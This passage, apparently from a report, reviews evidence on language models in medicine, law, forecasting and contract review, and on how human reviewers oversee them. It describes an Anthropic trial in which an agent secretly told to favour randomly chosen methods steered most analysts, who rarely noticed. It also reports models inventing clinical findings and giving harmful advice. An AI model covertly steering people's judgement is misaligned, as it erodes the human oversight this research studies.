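*A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O’Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial of AMIE, an experimental Google system adapted to cardiology. Two general cardiologists from a pool of nine assessed the records of each of 107 patients with suspected inherited heart disease, one with AMIE's help and one without. Specialists then compared the two assessments without knowing which cardiologist had used AMIE.

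The specialists preferred the assisted assessment in 46.7% of cases and the unassisted one in 32.7%, and called the rest ties. They found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of assisted assessments and 24.3% of unassisted ones. This benefit came from AMIE working with cardiologists who were qualified to challenge it. The cardiologists reported that AMIE had probably invented something clinically significant in 6.5% of cases. In one case, it described a finding that was not in the imaging report, then withdrew the finding when a cardiologist challenged it.

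In most of these studies, the model receives a ready-made patient file. Microsoft's MAI-DxO has to build the file itself, using a simulated panel of medical experts to choose which questions to ask and which tests to order. *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) describes a study in *Science* that tested it on more than 300 unusual cases. It was more than twice as accurate as general physicians who could use textbooks and the internet. International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) reports accuracy of 83.2% for MAI-DxO and 36.1% for physicians on cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and 80.3% and 46.8% on emergency cases. The estimated cost of the tests was also lower.

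This partly answers the objection to ready-made files, but the work-ups were still simulated. A general physician who met one of the harder cases in practice would probably refer the patient to a specialist, so 36.1% understates how well the existing process handles them. The emergency cases are closer to ordinary work, and the gap there was smaller. Microsoft's researchers next plan to test the tool on triage in a Boston emergency department's waiting room.

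### Real patients in Kenya

The largest tests on real patients took place at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in and around Nairobi. Its AI Consult tool uses GPT-4o to check a clinician's notes during the visit, but the clinician still makes every decision. The tool shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for optional advice, and red for a warning the clinician must read before continuing.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without an AI decision support tool. Doctors who reviewed the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the group with the tool. The tool prevented a diagnostic error in about 5.5% of visits. These figures imply that clinicians without it made a diagnostic error in roughly 35% of visits (5.5 / 0.16).

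In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers worked for Penda, OpenAI and the county government. The reviewers judged care from written notes, so a tool that improved the notes could make the care look better than it was.

Agweyu and colleagues then ran a randomised trial at Penda with 103 clinical officers and 9,691 patients. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. The groups were spread unevenly across the clinics, and after adjustment for clinic and clinician, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit.

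Clinicians with the tool wrote better notes, and their odds of recording an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher. Better decisions may not have been able to change the main outcome much, since about 98% of patients in each group avoided treatment failure. They can still matter greatly to an individual patient. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer who says the tool helped her catch a baby's heart defect that she would otherwise have missed. A specialist confirmed the diagnosis and began treatment.

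### Judges and precedent

Models are harder to compare with judges than with doctors, because a later test sometimes reveals the right answer in a medical case but usually not in a legal one. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) tested GPT-4o with an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 American federal judges and a group of students. The model, judges and students all decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case, based on a real case from the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (Posner and Saran, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, 2025). The researchers varied whether the file portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent, meaning earlier rulings on the same legal question.

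Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. The same was true of the students, whereas the judges responded to sympathy rather than precedent. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges, but none worked.

If judges should follow precedent even when they sympathize with a defendant, GPT-4o did better than the judges. Following precedent treats like cases alike and lets people predict how a court will rule, so they can settle disputes without going to court. If sympathy changes the result, a defendant may benefit from a moving life story that has nothing to do with the legal question.

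The case for the judges is that people who write general rules can't foresee every situation. A precedent may be unjust or fit a new case badly, and courts would never correct it if every judge followed it. A judge may also feel sympathy because of something morally relevant that the rule leaves out. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*, the newspaper's view was that the result revealed either the judges' fallibility or their superior wisdom.

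The experiment can't show which of these views is right because it measured what influenced the decisions, not whether they were just. It also used only four versions of one case, with about eight judges per version. Its results don't show that language models ignore irrelevant details in general, since the defendant's dialect of English changed how often models chose to convict in the dialect study.

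In an April 2026 lecture, described in University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner argued that models were unlikely to replace human judges any time soon. He does not conclude that courts should let models decide their cases. Whether a machine may legitimately judge a person is a separate moral and legal question.

### Picking business plans

Investors face a similar problem, because years may pass before they learn whether they backed the right company. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Promise and Pitfalls of AI in Strategic Decision-Making* describes a study by Doshi and colleagues in which language models compared pairs of business plans from the same industry and picked the one they judged more likely to succeed. AI had written 60 of the plans, and people had entered the other 60 in a competition.

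Single judgements were unreliable. When the researchers swapped the order of the plans, the most consistent set-up picked the same plan 80.9% of the time, and the least consistent only 29.9%. Choosing at random would give 50%, so the least consistent set-up mostly picked by position.

The researchers then combined many judgements from several companies' models, using different prompts and assigned roles such as founder or investor. The combined scores correlated at about 0.67 with those of human experts, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In the first set of plans, the combined evaluation matched the experts' choice of best plan in five of ten industries. People without expertise matched it in two, and random guessing would match it in between one and two on average if each industry had six plans. Adding more judgements improved agreement more than varying the models and prompts did.

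This is good evidence that a firm shouldn't rely on one answer from one model, but weaker evidence that the combined model can predict success, because it was judged against experts' opinions. If the experts overrate fashionable industries and the models have learned the same preference from what people write, they will agree and both be wrong.

### Forecasting

Forecasting avoids this problem because events eventually show who was right. The answers also don't exist yet when the model makes its forecast, so it can't have memorised them.

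Models have improved quickly at forecasting. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026), a company that runs forecasting contests, said its professional forecasters were still ahead of AI and projected that AI could pass them by mid-2027. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that on 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. In July, an analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute had suggested that AI systems were level with superforecasters, the most accurate human forecasters, on a different set of questions.

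The best forecasting systems add several techniques to ordinary language models. Some have models from different companies research parts of a question and debate the answer. Developers can also test a system repeatedly on the same past event, giving it only the information available beforehand and changing its instructions between attempts, which they can't do with a human forecaster who remembers what happened.

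Winning one forecasting tournament is partly luck, especially when many AIs enter. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares such wins to exhibition matches and says they don't prove that AI forecasts as well as human forecasters. He still thinks the two are now close in ability. An AI can do in half an hour research that would take him a week, which reduces the need for the judgement people use as a shortcut.

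Decision makers also need to forecast what would happen under each option. A minister considering a tax cut, for example, needs to know how likely a recession is with the cut and without it. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI did significantly worse on such conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested it about a year earlier. The experts consulted for the article believed that AI was still behind top superforecasters on these questions.

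### The case for letting models decide

The evidence for delegating decisions to AI for the sake of accuracy is strongest when all the relevant facts are written down or the system can look them up. GPT-4 outscored doctors on written diagnoses, and AI forecasters now compete with the best human forecasters. A person who reviews every answer may lose some of the advantage, as the doctors in the 2024 trial did, and a meta-analysis of human–AI combinations suggests that this is common.

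Models can also be more consistent than professionals, but this is not guaranteed, as the business plans show. A firm can buy a hundred judgements from a model for less than one from an expert, so repeating a judgement to reduce noise is practical with a model but rarely with a professional.

The savings in time and money depend on how much human work remains. AI Consult cost about four cents per patient, but the median visit lasted 11 minutes with or without it. In the patient-care trial, GPT-4 made doctors slower. A clinic that keeps the clinician and adds a model pays for both. The large savings come from removing the clinician, and neither trial at Penda tested that.

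The best argument for using language models may be that they can help people who have no access to an expert. O'Sullivan and colleagues report that 27 American states have no centre of excellence for one inherited heart disease, and that about 60% of Americans with the disease are undiagnosed. A patient in one of those states would realistically see a general cardiologist, so the relevant comparison is between that cardiologist's care with and without AMIE.

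### What written cases leave out

Doctors have to gather information before they can weigh it. Goh and colleagues caution that clinicians had selected and summarised the information in the study's diagnostic cases, so the scores don't measure skill at interviewing a patient or noticing what she leaves out. Research on formulas has the same limit. People seem to be better at collecting information than at combining it, and someone has to collect the information that goes into a formula.

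A model can reason soundly and still reach a wrong conclusion if it lacks a relevant fact. AMIE was given two tests that disagreed about how well a patient's heart pumped, and it concluded that one must be mistaken. The patient had received treatment between the tests and both results were right, but AMIE had no access to the dates.

Even with a written case, models are weaker at the start of the diagnostic process. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on 29 standard cases and found that they did worst at listing the possible diagnoses and better at naming the final one. Systems that interview patients or choose tests depend less on a prepared file, but they also need trials with real patients.

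### When experts disagree about the answer

A model's score also depends on who grades it. In the patient-care trial, agreement between graders was 0.90 for one case but 0.58 for another, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. At Penda, the tool's measured reduction in treatment errors was 13% when doctors reviewed the notes and 22% when GPT-4.1 did.

Judgements of harm vary even more. Penda's staff checked 100 random cases from an early version of AI Consult and found no unsafe advice. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found actively harmful recommendations in 7.8% of them. At that rate, the chance of finding none in Penda's sample would have been about 0.03% (0.922¹⁰⁰). The tool may have changed between the two checks, but the reviewers probably also had different standards for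 harm.

### Rare, severe errors

In the same 1,469 records, the advice followed local guidelines 99% of the time, but 67 of the 115 harmful recommendations ended up in the clinicians' final notes. In 118 visits, the tool fully removed a risk from the clinicians' original notes. The second count is higher, which favors the tool, but a clinic also needs to know how severe the errors were, because a dangerous dose and a minor omission count equally in these totals.

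Small trials are bad at finding rare fatal errors. If a model makes a fatal mistake once in 1,000 cases, a test with 100 cases will miss it about 90% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰). A test needs about 3,000 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once. Comparing the model with people takes many more cases, because people also make fatal mistakes and researchers have to tell the two rates apart.

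The randomised trial at Penda recorded six deaths and 27 hospital admissions. Independent reviewers found that the tool had caused none of them. But Agweyu and colleagues warn that their trial was too small to detect rare severe harm. Based on simulations, they estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest difference in such events.

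## Experiments on the people who check the model

Clinicians at Penda made the final decision about every patient, yet most of the harmful recommendations that reviewers found in one set of records ended up in the clinicians' final notes. Human oversight works only if people who can reject recommendations reject the bad ones. Researchers test whether they do by controlling the advice people receive and recording how they respond.

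### Automation bias in cockpits and clinics

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka named automation bias in the 1990s, in research on pilots. In one simulator study, professional pilots shut down an engine after a false fire warning, although their other instruments showed nothing wrong. People also miss problems because a machine gave no warning. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer-aided detection. The six most skilled readers were significantly worse at detecting difficult cancers with the tool. Unlike a warning light, a language model can explain its advice in fluent prose, which could help a reviewer find a mistake or make the mistake more convincing.

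### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (October 2026) reports a randomised trial with 50 professional analysts. The trial used choices with no single right answer to test the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter.

The analysts specialised in causal inference, which uses data to estimate what effect something had. They spent about an hour working with Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, running on Claude Opus 4.8. Their client was a fictional farming cooperative with an advisory programme for its members. Each analyst had to estimate how much the programme raised productivity, then recommend whether to expand it or end it.

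The estimate depended on four choices of method, each with two defensible options. An analyst could measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar of operating cost. She could compare the productivity of enrolled farms and other farms after adjusting for their differences, or compare how much each group's productivity had changed over time. She also had to decide whether to assess all members or only enrolled farms, and how to weight the data.

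A coin flip decided which option the agent would favour. Instructions hidden from the analysts told it to make the best honest case for that option, without misrepresenting the data, and to change its position if the evidence clearly pointed the other way.

Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin report in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* that analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time. Without any influence, analysts and agents would have agreed about half the time. OBOZ.UA's *ШІ непомітно маніпулює нашими рішеннями*, a Ukrainian news report on the trial, gives the figure for each choice.

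| Choice | Analysts who chose the agent's option |
|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | 92% |
| Weighting of the data | 90% |
| Method of comparison | 82% |
| Farms covered | 81% |

The trial's main estimate is the same result written as a difference. If analysts choose an option 86% of the time when the agent favours it and 14% when the agent opposes it, the agent's preference has moved the rate by 86 − 14 = 72 percentage points.

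Some analysts stated a view before the agent gave its own. They changed their choice in 60% of cases when the agent disagreed and in 6% when it agreed, according to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian news report. People sometimes change their minds for other reasons, so the 6% is a useful baseline, and the agent's disagreement can explain the difference of more than 50 points.

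The analysts rarely acknowledged this influence when they justified their choices afterwards. Although 77% reused the agent's arguments in at least one answer, sometimes almost word for word, only 15% mentioned the agent. About half (52%) rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's, although the agent had swayed them about as much as it swayed the others. The Transmitter describes a similar result with estate agents, whose valuations moved towards a manipulated asking price as much as students' valuations did. The estate agents largely denied that the price had influenced them, while the students admitted it. An organisation may therefore learn little by asking its reviewers whether they think for themselves.

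### The weaker effect on the final recommendation

The researchers also used a coin flip to set the agent's preference about the final recommendation, but this preference had less effect. When the agent favoured expanding the programme, 54% of the analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it favoured the alternative. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, an Italian article, points out that the statistical evidence depends on the analysis. The p-value is 0.037 in the simple comparison and 0.069 in the main one, which adjusts for the analysts' characteristics. Both tests are one-tailed, meaning that they can detect a difference only in the expected direction. In an ordinary two-tailed test, 0.069 would be about 0.14, well above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

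By this stage the analysts had a numerical estimate, and the cooperative had said it wanted an improvement of at least 3% to 4%. Suppose one set of methods gives an estimate of 5% and another gives 2%. An analyst who accepted the agent's advice on methods could then apply the threshold herself and still reach the conclusion those methods made likely. Herdagdelen and colleagues found some support for this in an exploratory analysis. The agent's randomly assigned preferences on methods alone predicted 82% of the recommendations to expand or end the programme. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time.

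A manager who reviews only the final recommendation would find nothing wrong with it, because it follows from the estimate.

### How far the trial's result extends

Both options in the trial were always defensible, so it doesn't show that analysts accept bad advice. TecnoAndroid reasonably objects that following a sound argument is not the same as giving up one's judgement. An analyst with no strong preference loses nothing by accepting a colleague's suggestion, and 86% agreement would be unremarkable if the colleague were human. But the same agent can advise thousands of analysts. If research teams all use a model biased towards one method, their results will look like independent confirmation of each other, even though they partly reflect that bias.

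The researchers had deliberately strengthened the agents' preferences, which also made them argue for their assigned side more strongly than an agent normally would, so the effect in ordinary work may be smaller. The trial used only one task, and KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026) notes that the researchers registered their analysis plan after 17 participants had started. Registering late gives less protection against choosing an analysis to suit the results, but it could hardly account for a gap of 72 points.

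Another 11 analysts chose to work without an agent. They took a median of 90 minutes, compared with 65 for the 50 who used one, and six of the 11 made serious methodological errors, compared with three of the 50. The trial can't show how much of these differences was due to the agent, because the 11 were less experienced on average and had not been assigned to their group at random.

### Following a chatbot that is wrong

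An experimenter needs questions with right answers to test whether people catch mistakes. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people trick questions like the one about the bats in the cave. Some participants could consult a chatbot whenever they wanted. Hidden instructions made the chatbot answer some questions correctly and others incorrectly.

Participants consulted the chatbot on more than half of the questions. In the first of three experiments, access to a correct chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points compared with no chatbot, and access to a faulty one lowered it by 15 points. When participants consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, they followed it in 79.8% of trials. They also became more confident when they used it, even when they answered wrongly.

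The 79.8% rate at which participants followed the chatbot's wrong answers overstates the harm, because some would have made the same mistake without help. If participants consulted the chatbot in half of the faulty trials and followed it in 80% of those cases, about 40% of the faulty trials would have ended with its wrong answer. But accuracy fell by only 15 points.

Using the chatbot could still be worthwhile overall. If it is right with probability *p*, and people rely on it as they did in the experiment, access raises accuracy as long as

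25 × p > 15 × (1 − p)

which holds when *p* is above 37.5%. Good chatbots are right far more often than that on most questions. The average gain is little comfort when a single mistake is dangerous, however, and a reviewer's job is to find the minority of answers that are wrong.

Shaw and Nave call it "cognitive surrender" when people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish this from using a calculator, where a person hands over one step but still decides what to calculate. Participants who trusted AI more, and those who scored lower on reasoning ability or enjoyed mental effort less, were more likely to surrender. Paying participants for correct answers while giving them feedback after each question improved performance, but a faulty chatbot still lowered their accuracy.

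### The loss of "I don't know"

A reviewer who doesn't know enough to judge a case should admit it, so that someone else can look. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI advice discourages this. In five experiments with 3,132 people, they asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer.

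The researchers picked these questions because their model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong. Following a reliable adviser is sensible, so questions the model got right would not have tested participants' judgement. In some versions, participants earned $0.10 for each right answer, lost $0.10 for each wrong one, and neither gained nor lost by declining to answer. In the fourth study, the advice appeared automatically instead of on request.

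| | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| Study 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| Study 2, no payment | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2, payment | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3, no payment | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3, payment | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4, no payment | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4, payment | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

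The most striking drop, from 44% to 3%, comes from Study 1b alone, but every row shows the same pattern. Fewer answers were right when AI was available, so some people must have given up answers they knew or could have guessed. In Study 2, average confidence without payment was 29.6 out of 100 for people without AI and 75.9 for people with it.

Payment made people more careful. In Study 3, it reduced how often they consulted the AI from 5.3 to 4.5 times out of six, and they declined to answer somewhat more often. But using the AI still lost them money. Based on the averages in the table, paid participants with AI answered 16% of questions correctly and 76% incorrectly, losing an average of 36 cents over six questions, while those without AI lost about 3 cents.

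These studies can't show how people behave with an adviser that is usually right, which Marcoccia and colleagues say remains untested. They checked several stronger models, which often answered the easier questions correctly. Forgetting a turtle's colour also harms nobody, while a nurse who is unsure about a dose has more reason to speak up. But ten cents is a larger incentive than many reviewers have to question an individual decision.

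### Reviewers given biased hiring advice

In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Kyra Wilson, Aylin Caliskan and colleagues (2025) tested whether human reviewers correct social bias. They asked 528 people to screen applicants for 16 occupations, using résumés that matched in quality and signalled race through names and group memberships. The researchers simulated the AI recommendations, which let them control how strongly the recommendations favoured one race.

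People selected applicants of different races at equal rates when they worked alone or with recommendations that showed no racial preference. When the recommendations favoured one group, people favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. Some remained vulnerable to the bias even when they thought the advice was poor or unimportant.

This experiment tests oversight more directly than the Anthropic trial, because choosing between equally qualified applicants by race is hard to defend. It also shows a limit of the paired audits described earlier. People who were fair on their own passed on the model's bias, so a firm whose audits find bias in its model but not in its recruiters can't assume that the recruiters will correct it.

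A reviewer sees only a few applicants at a time, and if four are equally good, choosing two White ones is not in itself a mistake. The bias becomes visible only when someone counts the choices over many vacancies, so an employer needs to monitor selection rates as well as individual decisions. The experiment did not use a firm's own recruiters, who might know the job better or feel more responsible for the outcome, but might also be more rushed.

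### When a person and a model do better together

People follow advice too readily in these experiments, but they can still do better with it than without it. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

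Combinations tended to gain when people were the better party and to lose when the AI was. Two of the experiments illustrate this.

| Accuracy | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

People who could recognise birds were probably better at telling when the AI had made a mistake, while people who could barely tell a fake review from a real one had little basis for overruling it. The American doctors with GPT-4 in the diagnosis trial resemble the people judging reviews. The cardiologists with AMIE resemble the people identifying birds, although the cardiology trial did not report how AMIE would have scored alone.

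Most of the systems in the meta-analysis predate current language models, and results were better for tasks that involved creating something, such as text, than for decisions. The standard is also demanding. A clinic that will keep its clinicians needs to know whether they do better with the tool than without it, and in the meta-analysis people on average did. A bank that could fully automate a decision has more reason to ask whether its reviewers improve on the system's decisions. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) examines this question by comparing clinicians' decisions with a simulation of what would have happened if they had always followed the AI.

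### Radiologists who made too little of good advice

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found the opposite problem among professional radiologists. Their AI estimated the probability of various conditions from chest X-rays and was not a language model. The researchers varied whether radiologists saw these predictions and whether they saw the patient's history.

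Seeing the patient's history improved radiologists' diagnoses, but seeing the AI's predictions did not on average, even though the predictions contained useful information. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight relative to their own reading. They also treated the two as separate pieces of evidence, when both came from the same image. If a shadow on an X-ray misleads the radiologist and the software in the same way, their agreement is much weaker evidence than it seems. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that, unless radiologists could correct these mistakes, it would usually be better to assign a case to either the radiologist or the AI than to have one assist the other.

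People often underuse advice outside medicine too. A review cited by Marcoccia and colleagues found that people typically move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's estimate, when averaging the two would be more accurate. University of Milano-Bicocca's *AI gives us access to plenty of advice* (2026) describes two experiments in which 89 people dealt with seven artificial advisers. The participants gave their own judgement too much weight even after the researchers had told them how good they and the adviser were. The resulting loss was especially large with the best advisers. Participants seemed to accept that the adviser knew more in general, but not that it knew more about the case in front of them.

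### How the same person can trust too much and too little

These findings conflict less than they seem to. A radiologist forms an opinion about an X-ray before she reads the software's number and has to be persuaded to change it, whereas someone who never noticed the turtle's colour has no opinion to defend. The analysts who changed sides did have opinions, but either answer to their questions was defensible, and the agent gave them arguments rather than just a number. No single experiment has varied all of these conditions, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

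One reviewer can also make both mistakes in the same batch. Suppose a model decides 200 cases and gets 180 right. The reviewer catches 4 of the 20 errors and overturns 9 of the 180 right answers because they look odd to her.

| | Model alone | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers kept | 180 | 171 |
| Errors corrected | 0 | 4 |
| Total right | 180 (90%) | 175 (87.5%) |

She relied on the model too much when she let 16 errors through, and too little when she overturned nine right answers. Telling her to trust the model less would help her catch more errors but would probably also make her overturn more right answers. She needs to get better at recognizing which answers are wrong.

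If the model is right with probability *p*, and the reviewer corrects a share *c* of its errors and overturns a share *o* of its right answers, review raises accuracy only when

(1 − p) × c > p × o

If a model is right 90% of the time, a reviewer raises accuracy only if the share of the model's errors she corrects (*c*) is more than nine times the share of its correct answers she overturns (*o*). If the model is right 99% of the time, *c* has to be more than 99 times *o*. A reviewer who improved a mediocre model's accuracy can therefore reduce a better model's accuracy without changing how she works. Her review may still be worthwhile, because correcting one dangerous error may matter more than several needless reversals.

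### Recording an answer before seeing the advice

In the simplest design, people decide first and see the model's answer afterwards. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this design and two similar ones, in which people had to wait for the advice or request it. As a group, the three designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, which makes those designs hard to keep using in a busy office.

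People who give their own answer before seeing the model's can still change their minds. In the Anthropic trial, when the agent disagreed with a view that analysts had already stated, they gave it up 60% of the time. The more dependable benefit of asking for an answer first is having a record of it. A hospital that stores both answers can count how often doctors changed a right answer to a wrong one and how often they did the reverse, and it needs both counts to judge whether the advice helps.

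The design takes longer, however, because the reviewer has to work through a case that the model has already done. It could also worsen the radiologists' problem, since people who have committed to an answer may defend it. It is more suitable when people are nearly as good as the model than when the model is far better.

### Showing the opposing case

The agents in the Anthropic trial argued for only one side. An analyst who had seen the best argument for each method might have noticed that the choice was open. Showing both arguments is most promising for judgement calls, where the danger is that nobody considers the alternative.

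A general instruction is not enough to make a model present an opposing case. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) audited an agent that helped people reflect on decisions. The agent challenged users in about 1% of turns both in a study where the prompt asked it to and in one where the prompt did not mention challenge. It did follow rules that can be checked in the output, such as a limit on the length of replies. An operator who wants an opposing case should therefore require a separate section for it and have software reject any recommendation without that section.

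Showing reviewers opposing arguments is also risky when one side is plainly right. A model can write a fluent argument for the wrong diagnosis, and a reviewer who tends to overturn odd-looking answers may find it persuasive. A hospital could show the opposing argument only when the model gives the competing diagnoses similar probabilities.

### Close review of a random sample

A person who has to approve 400 decisions a day has about a minute for each. The same person could instead examine 20 of them properly, which would show the operator how often the model is wrong. The other 380 would take effect without review, so this design is unsuitable for irreversible decisions.

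If reviewers closely examine 200 randomly chosen decisions and find ten errors, the estimated error rate is 5%, plus or minus about three percentage points. This is precise enough to detect a rise from 5% to 10% after a model update, but not a rise from 5% to 6%. The sample has to be random, because reviewers who see only the cases where the model has low confidence will never find the mistakes it makes with high confidence, such as Jev's wrong answers to the adapted conjunction problem.

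By comparing outcomes between groups in a sample, reviewers can also detect bias that no single case would show, as in the hiring experiment. This requires many more cases than estimating an overall error rate.

### Planting errors to test the reviewers

A firm can measure what share of errors its reviewers catch by planting errors in their work. Airports do this with baggage screeners, whose machines sometimes add the image of a weapon to an X-ray of an ordinary bag. If reviewers catch 15 of 50 planted errors, their estimated catch rate is 30%, give or take 13 percentage points. The firm can use this rate in the deferral rule to work out which cases are worth reviewing.

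Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert by making errors more common. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search for tools among other objects in simulated luggage scans. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. The task was visual, so the figures may not apply to loan files, but they suggest that reviewers will miss a larger share of a model's errors as those errors become rarer.

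The method fails if reviewers learn to recognise the planted errors, or if those errors differ from the model's real mistakes. The firm also needs a reliable way to remove every planted error before anyone acts on it.

*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) reports an experiment in which 167 security analysts sorted emails into harmless and malicious. The AI agent had classified every email in the set correctly, so the researchers planted false alarms and missed attacks, which lowered its precision (the share of flagged emails that were malicious) and its recall (the share of malicious emails it flagged) to 80%. One group saw the agent's verdicts, and another saw the emails in the same order without any mention of AI. Comparing these two groups separates the influence of the verdicts from the benefit of a well-sorted queue, which most studies of AI advice can't do.

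### Fewer reviews, chosen with more care

In the product studied in the phishing trial, analysts review only the emails that the agent judges malicious, and the agent closes the rest. Analysts can then spend more time on each email they review, but nobody checks the attacks the agent misses. At a recall of 80%, the agent would close 20 of every 100 malicious emails without human review, compared with one at a recall of 99%.

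Whether to review those closed emails depends on the analysts as well as the agent. If analysts checked the whole queue and caught one in five of the attacks the agent missed, they would find four of the 20. They would also have to read every harmless message, and might read the flagged ones less carefully. The wider review is easier to justify if they would catch nearly all of the 20.

The same reasoning applies to loans and diagnoses, but the advice to review fewer cases is good only if reviewers spend the time saved on the cases that remain. If a bank sends an officer one case in ten but gives her ten times as many customers, she again has only a minute per decision.

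## Records from organisations that use models to decide

Unlike most experiments on oversight, usage logs, court files and investigative reporting cover decisions made under a real workload and with real consequences, such as the loss of a grant or a hospital contract. But these records usually lack a comparison group, because organisations rarely use a model for only some of their cases.

These records also depend on disclosure. Companies choose which logs to publish, and government prompts tend to become public through a leak or lawsuit after something has gone wrong. Researchers can use such cases to learn how a process fails, but not to estimate how often it fails.

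### Veterans' contracts

In February 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to review their contracts and grants within 30 days. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs 170 hospitals, had about 76,000 contracts. ProPublica, an American news organisation, reported in June 2025 that Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer, had used language models for the VA's review. He worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team then run by Elon Musk, and had no background in health care or government. He started on 17 March and had a first version of his program the next day.

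The program gave an older OpenAI model the first 10,000 characters of each contract, or about 2,500 words. The model first extracted details such as the contract number and total value. In a second pass over the same excerpt, it decided whether the contract was "munchable", meaning that the VA could cancel it. Lavingia then gave VA employees a list with the munchable contracts at the top.

Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, a reprint of ProPublica's analysis, quotes the tool's opening prompt: "You are an AI assistant that analyzes government contracts." The model had to summarise in a few sentences who the contract was with, what it supplied and who benefited, and to treat medical record systems that directly supported patient care as not "munchable". Under later instructions, it had to flag contracts that did not directly support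 patient care, that involved diversity programmes, or that covered work VA staff could do. ProPublica found that the prompt did not define terms such as "core medical/benefits" or "necessary consultant", and that it required the model to judge whether prices were reasonable without giving it any way to tell.

The model valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, about $37 billion in total, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Public databases already held the correct values. Lavingia said VA staff later fixed these errors. The next table shows mistakes about what to cancel.

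| Contract flagged | Model's reason | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Office internet service | Far removed from patient care, and staff could probably provide it | The VA cannot work without internet access |
| Checks on medical records and billing | A "soft service", though essential | The model flagged work that it had itself called essential |
| Maintenance of ceiling lifts | Assumed to be administrative, since it found no details | Staff use the lifts to move patients safely |

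Running the program several times and taking the most common answer would have fixed few of these mistakes, because they came from the instructions and the missing pages. The revisions to the prompt probably made the bias towards flagging contracts worse. ProPublica found that the only clarifications based on past errors dealt with contracts the model had failed to flag. Lavingia said a colleague had probably complained that an earlier version wasn't aggressive enough.

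The program flagged more than 2,000 contracts. Lavingia said none ended "without human review", and the VA said contracting experts and senior staff reviewed decisions several times. However, VA employees told ProPublica they couldn't see who made the final decisions. During earlier cancellations, before Lavingia arrived, some employees had only hours to defend a contract, and one internal email limited each justification to 255 characters. The email doesn't show how the VA reviewed Lavingia's list.

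The VA said it had cancelled nearly 600 contracts in all. ProPublica found at least two dozen of them on the list, including one to maintain a gene-sequencing device used to develop cancer treatments. Nobody outside the VA can tell whether officials would have cancelled those contracts anyway. ProPublica also reported that two senators later asked the department's inspector general to investigate.

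### Humanities grants

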